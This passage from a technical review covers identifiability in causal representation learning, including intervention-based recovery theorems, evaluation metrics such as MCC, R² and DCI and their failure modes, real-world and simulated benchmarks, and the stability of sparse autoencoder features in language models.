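Ng and colleagues allow both a general decoder, which need only be invertible and sufficiently smooth, and general datasets, whose interventions can be soft, target several variables at once, and have unknown targets. But they require each latent variable to be a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise. A second theorem lets the variance of the noise depend on the causes too. The learner recovers the whole graph, and recovers the variables up to the surrounded-node ambiguity.

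The method uses second and third derivatives of the log density. The second derivative with respect to two different variables is zero everywhere exactly when they are independent given all the others. Second derivatives can therefore be used to find which variables are linked, but not the direction of the links, because the derivative is the same in either order.

Third derivatives supply the direction. Let V2 = V1² + U2. The log density is

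log p1(v1) − ½ · (v2 − v1²)² + constant

Differentiating twice with respect to v2 gives −1, a constant, while differentiating twice with respect to v1 gives an expression that contains 2 · v2. With additive Gaussian noise, the second derivative with respect to a variable without effects is always constant, which lets the learner find the last variable in the causal order. The method then removes that variable and repeats. If all the equations were linear, every third derivative would be zero, so this test could not distinguish the variables.

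For two variables joined by an arrow, the theorem also requires at least eight datasets with sufficiently different mechanisms. For ten variables that are all adjacent, it requires at least 284, whereas paired perfect interventions would require 20. The simulations covered only three latent variables.

### Interventions on several variables at once

Jin and Syrgkanis point out that a researcher who does not yet know the latent variables can hardly ensure that an experiment changes only one of them. Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024) study interventions with unknown sets of targets, assuming a linear decoder, in *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions*.

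Suppose that three datasets target V1 and V2, V1 and V3, and V2 and V3. Let D1, D2 and D3 be the score differences that interventions on the single variables would produce. If an intervention on several variables simply adds these up, then

(D1 + D2) + (D1 + D3) − (D2 + D3) = 2 · D1

and the learner can obtain the effect of an intervention on V1 alone, although no such experiment took place. This would not work if V1 and V2 always changed together.

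The general condition is that the lists of targets, written as columns of zeros and ones, include n linearly independent columns. With perfect interventions and additive noise, the learner can then recover every variable up to order and scale. Recovering the graph also requires a weak form of faithfulness. With soft interventions, the learner again recovers each variable only mixed with its ancestors, and the graph only up to transitive closure. The calculation depends on the strong assumption that an intervention changes V1 in the same way in every dataset that targets it.

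### Recovering a block of variables

If the available interventions cannot separate individual variables, the learner may still be able to separate a group of them from the rest. Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, consider the block of all variables that at least one intervention targets. The interventions can be soft, and their targets can be unknown and overlapping. The decoder can be any smooth invertible function. The theorem has two main conditions:

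- Every direct cause of a variable in the block is also in the block.
- At almost every point, the score differences span as many dimensions as the block has variables.

The first condition means that the score differences involve only coordinates in the block. Suppose that an encoder confines them to m learned coordinates, where m is the size of the block. For any learned coordinate j outside those m, the conversion rule for scores gives

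Σᵢ (∂zᵢ/∂ẑⱼ) · Dᵢ = 0

where the sum runs over the true variables in the block and Dᵢ lists the score differences for variable i in all the datasets. By the second condition the lists Dᵢ are linearly independent, so every derivative in the sum is zero. The true block therefore depends only on the m chosen coordinates.

In the chain V1 → V2 → V3, sufficiently varied interventions on V1 and V2 would separate them from V3 but not from each other. Interventions on V2 alone would not meet the first condition, because V1 causes V2 but is not among the intervened variables.

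Acartürk and colleagues applied the idea to images of a simulated robot arm with six joints. They estimated the score differences by training classifiers to tell the datasets apart. In the first experiment, each joint had two matched perfect interventions, so the existing theory for single variables applied. Training used no labels, but the researchers afterwards used 1,000 labelled samples to fit the scale of each joint angle. They describe the method's accuracy as comparable to that of RoboPEPP, a supervised method trained on about 6,500 labelled poses, although RoboPEPP had the smaller error on four of the six joints.

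The second experiment violated the conditions of the block theorem because it used continuous videos, in which every joint moved to some extent and consecutive frames were similar. The model had 32 latent coordinates, some of them reserved for the joints. When it was trained only to reconstruct the images, the reserved coordinates explained 23% of the variance in the joint angles. A penalty on score differences outside the reserved coordinates raised this to 61%, while all 32 coordinates together explained 67%. The penalty evidently moved information about the joints into the reserved coordinates. However, 23% is a weak baseline, because without the penalty nothing in the training objective favors using those coordinates for the joints.

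### How the results compare

The table lists the main results for n latent variables, including matched pairs for comparison. "Full recovery" means recovery up to graph isomorphism and elementwise reparametrisation. All results assume an invertible decoder, and most require further technical conditions.

| Data | Main assumptions | Interventions needed | What the learner recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
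| One dataset | Smooth decoder | None | Neither the graph nor the variables |
| Matched pairs | Smooth decoder, faithfulness | Perfect, with every variable targeted in some pairs | Full recovery |
| Separate datasets, two variables | Smooth decoder, faithfulness, genericity | One perfect intervention per variable, plus a dataset without interventions | Full recovery |
| Separate datasets, known matches | Smooth decoder, faithfulness | Two perfect interventions per variable | Full recovery |
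| Separate datasets, unknown matches | Smooth decoder | Two perfect interventions per variable, plus a dataset without interventions | Full recovery |
| Separate datasets | Linear decoder, or linear Gaussian causal equations | One perfect intervention per variable, plus a dataset without interventions | Full recovery, with only linear changes of scale |
| Separate datasets, several targets at once | Linear decoder, additive noise, weak faithfulness | Perfect, with n linearly independent lists of targets, plus a dataset without interventions | Full recovery, with only linear changes of scale |
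| Separate datasets | Linear decoder | One soft intervention per variable, plus a dataset without interventions | Graph up to transitive closure, variables mixed with ancestors |
| Separate datasets | Linear decoder, sufficiently nonlinear causal equations | One soft intervention per variable, plus a dataset without interventions | Whole graph, variables mixed with surrounding causes |
| General datasets | Linear decoder and causal equations, non-Gaussian noise | n sufficiently varied datasets | Whole graph, variables mixed with surrounding causes |
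| General datasets | Smooth decoder, nonlinear causal equations, Gaussian noise | Many sufficiently varied datasets, at least eight for two linked variables | Whole graph, variables mixed with surrounding causes |
| Separate datasets, some variables never targeted | Smooth decoder, no causes outside the block | Soft or perfect, with score differences that span the block | The block as a whole, but not its separate variables |

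## How recovery is tested, and where the tests fail

Proofs of identifiability assume unlimited data and perfect training. To test how well a trained model recovers the true factors, researchers use data whose factors they know and score the learned variables against them. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA. The most common score was the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), used in 25 papers, followed by R² in nine and DCI disentanglement in two.

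### Three scores

To compute MCC, we calculate the correlation between every true factor and every learned coordinate. We then pair each factor with a different coordinate, choosing the pairs that make the average absolute correlation as large as possible:

MCC = (1/d) · max over pairings π of Σᵢ |corr(Vᵢ, Z_π(i))|

where d is the number of factors. With ordinary (Pearson) correlation, MCC equals 1 only if every learned coordinate is a true factor with a linear change of scale. With rank (Spearman) correlation it also equals 1 after a nonlinear change of scale, so this version matches recovery up to order and elementwise reparametrisation.

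R² is the share of each true factor's variance that a probe explains. The probe is a regression that predicts the factor from all the learned coordinates together, and it is usually scored on held-out data. A linear probe can undo any rotation, so a perfect score means only that the model has recovered the factors up to an invertible linear map and a shift.

DCI disentanglement also uses a probe, but looks at which coordinates the probe relies on. Let pᵢⱼ be the share of coordinate i's total importance that goes to predicting factor j. The score for the coordinate is

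Dᵢ = 1 − H(pᵢ)/log d

where the entropy H is 0 if the coordinate helps to predict only one factor and log d if it helps equally with all of them. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to more important coordinates. It equals 1 if no coordinate helps with two factors, even if several coordinates describe the same factor.

The table shows the scores for the two-object example, where V1 and V2 have a correlation of 0.6. The scores are computed with Pearson correlation and a linear probe, and importance is measured by the size of the probe's coefficients after scaling every variable to variance 1.

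| Learned variables | Disentangled? | MCC | R² | DCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 · V2 and 2 · V1 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| V1 and sinh(V2) | yes | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| V1 + 0.5 · V2 and V2 + 0.5 · V1 | no | 0.96 | 1 | 0.08 |
| U1 and U2 | no | 0.90 | 1 | 0.36 |

In the third row, each learned variable blends both positions, but MCC is as high as in the second row, where only the scale of V2 is different. If ρ is the correlation between V1 and V2, the MCC in the third row is

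(1 + 0.5ρ)/√(1.25 + ρ)

The score is 0.89 for independent factors, 0.96 for ρ = 0.6 and 0.99 for ρ = 0.9, although the encoder is equally entangled in all three cases. The score rises because two highly correlated factors are nearly the same variable, so any blend of them with positive weights correlates strongly with both.

Rank correlation raises the second row's score to 1 but leaves the third's at 0.95. A more flexible probe would raise R² and DCI in the second row to about 1. The fourth row is the spurious ICA solution, which has an MCC of 0.90 even though its model has no causal arrow.

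### Stress tests with constructed encoders

Joshi and colleagues tested the scores without training any models. They generated true factors, usually 1,000 samples of five factors, and transformed them in known ways to imitate good and bad encoders. Any misleading result therefore came from the score, not from a failure of training.

When factors were strongly correlated, entangled encoders scored up to 0.97 on MCC. DCI fell close to zero under even moderate entanglement. Joshi and colleagues count this low DCI score as a false negative because the encoder had kept all the information, although a low score is appropriate if the aim is disentanglement.

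Another test removed factors. DCI can be perfect even when an encoder has lost nine of ten independent factors, because no coordinate helps predict a lost factor, so that factor receives no importance and drops out of the average. The proof assumes unlimited data, though, and Joshi and colleagues describe DCI as declining in a plot based on 1,000 samples. MCC stayed at 1 because their version averages only over matched pairs. Dividing by all ten factors would have given 0.1, about the same as R².

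Extra coordinates can distort the scores in either direction. If an encoder represents each angle by its sine and cosine, the two together determine the angle, but neither correlates perfectly with it. MCC was about 0.85 for encodings with two coordinates per factor and about 0.65 for those that spread each factor over ten. The DCI score of a linearly entangled encoder rose from 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of coordinates per factor grew from 1.5 to 10.

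Even random numbers can score well. In a sample of size n, unrelated variables have chance correlations of around 1/√n, and MCC picks out the largest ones. For m random coordinates and far fewer factors, Joshi and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound of

√(2 · ln m / n)

In their experiments, noise reached an MCC of 0.83 with half as many coordinates as samples, while R² stayed near zero. They warn against using MCC when m/n is above 0.1, but the ratio alone is a poor guide. At a ratio of 0.5, the formula gives 0.48 for 10 coordinates and 20 samples but 0.08 for 1,000 coordinates and 2,000 samples. They also recommend a better safeguard, which is to report the score of random coordinates with the same m, n and d alongside the real result.

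### Which factors should count as the true ones?

All these scores need a list of true factors, and there may be more than one reasonable list. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit in which current flows through a resistor. Sensors record the temperature T, the resistance R, the current I and the voltage V. Two physical laws connect them:

R = R₀ · (1 + α · (T − T₀))
V = I · R

Suppose R₀ is 100 ohms and α is 0.004 per degree. At 25 degrees above T₀, the resistance is 110 ohms, and a current of 0.1 amps requires 11 volts. We can measure all four quantities, but once we know T and I, we can calculate the resistance and voltage.

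An encoder that returns only temperature (T) and current (I) has therefore lost no information. One that returns voltage (V) has found a real quantity, even though V can be computed from I and the resistance R. The best set of variables depends on the purpose. An engineer choosing a power supply needs voltage and current, while one worried about overheating needs temperature. The causal description can also vary, since a battery sets the voltage and the current depends on it, whereas a current source sets the current and the voltage depends on it.

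The scores respond inconsistently to this redundancy. R² and DCI hardly fell when the encoder dropped a factor that was a function of one other factor, as R is of T. When the dropped factor depended on two others, as V does on I and R, every score either fell as if the harmless omission were a real loss or did not respond to omissions at all.

### A test with real light

Most methods for causal representation learning have been tested only on synthetic data, often generated to fit their own assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) uses a physical experiment instead. Its "light tunnel" contains a lamp with adjustable red, green and blue brightness, two rotating polarisers, a camera and several light sensors. The true factors are the three brightness levels and the two polariser angles. The researchers drew their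 values from causal models of their own, so the experiment tests assumptions about the decoder but not assumptions about causes in nature.

They also built a noise-free simulation of the tunnel by training a neural network to imitate the camera and writing formulas for the sensors. If a method worked on the simulation but failed on the real images, the difference between the two decoders was the likely cause.

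A contrastive method based on the theorem for linear Gaussian causes and a general decoder did much worse on real images than on simulated ones. It received 60,000 images from six environments. Its mean correlation coefficient (MCC) was 0.891 on the simulated images, though correlations between the factors may have inflated this score. On the real images, the MCC was 0.285, and the average number of errors in the learned graph rose from 2 to 7.6.

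Gamella and colleagues attribute the drop to noise. The method's implementation assumes that the same settings always produce the same image, but the lamp flickers 2,000 times a second and the sensors add their own errors. The polariser angles affect the size of the noise, so even a theorem that allows additive noise with a fixed distribution would not apply.

A second method looks for factors shared by different kinds of measurement. It recovered the three brightness levels from the images and one group of sensors, even though that group violated the method's assumption of an invertible decoder. But it failed to recover either polariser angle from the images and an angle sensor, although the sensor's reading was almost a copy of the angle. The brightness of the image depends on the difference between the two angles, and each individual angle is visible only in faint reflections around the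 edge. The images did contain enough information, because a supervised network with the same architecture could recover the angles from them.

The third method, CITRIS, uses sequences in which the learner knows the target of every intervention. The average R² between its learned variables and the factors assigned to them was 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on simulated data. Neither CITRIS nor the second method did much better without noise, so a violated assumption about noise can't be the main reason for the low scores. Gamella and colleagues suspect problems with training, architecture or sample size. They also left out a step of the original CITRIS procedure that uses the true factors to select a model, because a real user would not have those factors.

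### Larger benchmarks

*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of about 200,000 images and 300 million video frames from realistic simulations, including falling objects, robots and traffic. The table shows scores averaged over three image scenes, including a ball on a slope and a cylinder compressing a spring.

| Method | MCC | R² | Mismatch with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
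| Supervised network | 0.99 | 0.99 | none, because it learns from the true factors |
| Sufficient Change | 0.58 | 0.91 | needs at least 2n + 1 environments for n factors, but had 4 |
| Contrastive Learning | 0.43 | 0.97 | aims to recover blocks of factors, not single ones |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 | aims to recover blocks of factors, not single ones |
| Mechanism Sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 | needs a sparse causal graph |

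The supervised result shows that the images contain the factors and that the network can extract them. Three of the other methods also kept most of this information, as their R² scores show, but did not separate it into individual factors. For the two methods that aim to recover blocks of factors, a low MCC does not contradict the theory.

Chen and colleagues then generated a new version of the spring scene with enough environments for the Sufficient Change method, and the method's MCC clearly improved. In a separate test on images of people, incorrect environment labels lowered its R² to −6.77, which is far worse than always guessing the average. On two video scenes, none of five methods had an MCC above about 0.25.

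Recovery depends on the training task as well as on assumptions about the data. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* reports tests on the same benchmark that kept the causal constraint fixed and changed only the training task, for example from reconstructing images to matching different views of the same image. MCC ranged from 0.08 to 0.36 on robot videos and from 0.38 to 0.62 on images of the ball, while R² never fell below 0.69. Contrastive training did best on both.

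Recovery has also succeeded on simpler data. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) applies a method for discrete latent variables to 10,000 generated images of balls on a seesaw, each reduced to 256 black or white pixels. Two variables determine the seesaw's position, which determines whether a hidden ball becomes visible. The method recovered this graph exactly, but the researchers had designed the scene themselves, and it had only four latent variables.

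### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice?

Recovery is harder to test for sparse autoencoders, whose concept vectors many papers call features, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Researchers usually test whether separate training runs find the same features.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes a common procedure that compares the feature vectors from two runs by cosine similarity (1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) and counts a feature as shared if its best match exceeds 0.7. Unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions rarely come that close, but this threshold allows angles of up to about 45°. If one run produced two perpendicular features and another produced the same pair rotated by 45°, each feature's best match would have a similarity of 0.707, and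 both features would count as shared.

Reported agreement between training runs varies widely. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B and found that runs with different random seeds shared only 30% of their features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on the much smaller GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features appeared in nearly all of the runs or almost none.

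Agreement also depends on how many features the autoencoder uses at once. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable when the autoencoder used 64 features per activation, 56% when it used 128, and almost none when it used 256. At the first two settings, stability rose with the amount of training data. Six statistics from a single run could also predict which features were stable, ranking a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time. A user may therefore not need to train many autoencoders to find the unstable features.

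Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing a sample of the unstable features changed the language model's predictions only slightly, while removing a quarter as many stable features harmed them much more. The unstable features often responded to punctuation or fragments of words.

The unstable features differed from run to run, but together they covered similar subspaces. This resembles recovering a block of variables without separating its members. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data whose true features they knew. The evidence for GPT-2 is less specific because the unstable features effectively filled about 60% of the available dimensions.

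### When theory guarantees the same features

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an autoencoder nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data agree approximately, up to the order and sign of the features. The runs must agree on both the feature vectors and the codes, which list how strongly each feature is active in each activation.

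Agreement on the vectors does not guarantee agreement on the codes. Consider three features in a plane:

a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), c = (0.71, 0.71)

The activation (2, 1) equals both 2a + b and a + 1.41c. Both codes use two features and reconstruct the activation perfectly, so two runs with identical features could differ in whether b or c is active.

The ambiguity arises because a + b − 1.41c is zero even though its coefficients are not. Nelson and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring

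(1 − δ) · ‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ) · ‖z‖²

for a small δ, where D contains the feature vectors and z is a code. In the example, z = (1, 1, −1.41) has squared length 4 but Dz has length 0. Checking every sparse combination is impractical, so Nelson and colleagues check only combinations of features that are active in pairs of real activations. With this condition, low reconstruction error, dense sampling and enough variety in which features occur together, they prove near-identifiability.

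A theorem in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) requires sparse, nearly orthogonal features and at least as many data points as features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, argues that language models are unlikely to meet such conditions, because many of their features probably point in similar directions. It suggests retraining a language model around a fixed sparse autoencoder so that the conditions hold. This would make the features easier to identify, but they would be features of the retrained model rather than the original.

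The linearity assumption may also be wrong. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what a learner can recover when the decoder is nonlinear and there are no labels or interventions. Under technical conditions, a sparsity penalty lets the learner separate factors that affect two groups of observed variables from those that affect only one. For example, it could separate lighting that affects a whole image from the position of an object in one half. Factors that affect exactly the same variables may stay mixed.

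### Two readings of the evidence

Paulo and Belrose think an autoencoder provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a complete list of the features the model uses. The training objective supports this view because it rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and recovering a particular latent structure is a separate goal, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out. Interpretable features are also weak evidence of recovery. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues, who obtained plausible explanations for features from language models with random weights.

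Much of the instability may come from fixable defects in the autoencoders. Nelson and colleagues modified the standard design, for example by allowing negative coefficients so that one vector can represent two opposite directions. The new versions had lower reconstruction error and agreed more closely between runs, and their features satisfied the approximate condition for near-identifiability.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proposes that language models have basic features that sufficiently large autoencoders will recover. The theory assumes that for any two features, some inputs activate the first without the second and others do the reverse. It predicts that larger autoencoders trained on the same data will retain a growing set of features from smaller ones. If many of these features split or merge as autoencoders grow, that would be evidence against the theory.

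Low agreement between the features that different sparse autoencoders learn is more conclusive than high agreement. Two very different sets of features can't both be the unique true set, but sparse autoencoders could agree because they share a bias, as β-VAEs do.

### Interventions on activations

Identifiability theorems that require interventional data assume interventions on the true latent variables. Researchers can change a language model's activations directly, but this does not necessarily provide such data. When they change a feature from an autoencoder, the autoencoder defines what counts as changing one variable.

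Suppose one run produces perpendicular unit vectors a and b, and another produces (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2. For the activation 3a + b, switching off a leaves b, but switching off the other run's first feature leaves 2a + 2b. Squires and Ravikumar give this kind of discrepancy as a reason to want unique features, since the "same" intervention on a concept can change the model in different ways.

Both experiments measure real effects on the model's output, but they do not show which pair of features is correct. As with Spirtes's two particles, intervening on one variable in either description means intervening on two in the other. A researcher could choose between the pairs by assuming that true features have simpler or more separate effects on later layers, but the experiments do not test that assumption.

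Changes to the input are more informative if the researcher can define them without using the autoencoder. For example, the researcher could translate a set of prompts into French, keeping their meaning as similar as possible, and compare the activations before and after. If the translation changed only the language, the prompts and their translations would resemble the matched pairs discussed earlier. But it would probably also change word order, sentence length and tone, so the researcher would still have to justify treating it as an intervention on a single factor.
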